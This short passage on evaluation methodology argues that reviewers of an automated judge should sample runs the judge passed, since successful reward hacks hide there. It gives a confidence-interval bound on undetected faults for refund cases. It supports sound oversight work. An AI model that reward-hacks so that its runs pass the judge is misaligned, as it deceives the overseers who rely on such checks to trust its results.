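A new test should include runs that the judge passed, because successful reward hacks will be among them. Reviewing only the flagged runs would reveal false alarms but no missed faults. The sample also has to be fairly large, because even if people read 100 passed runs and find no faults, the 95% confidence interval for the share of faulty runs still reaches 3.6%, or 360 in every 10,000 refund cases that the judge passes.
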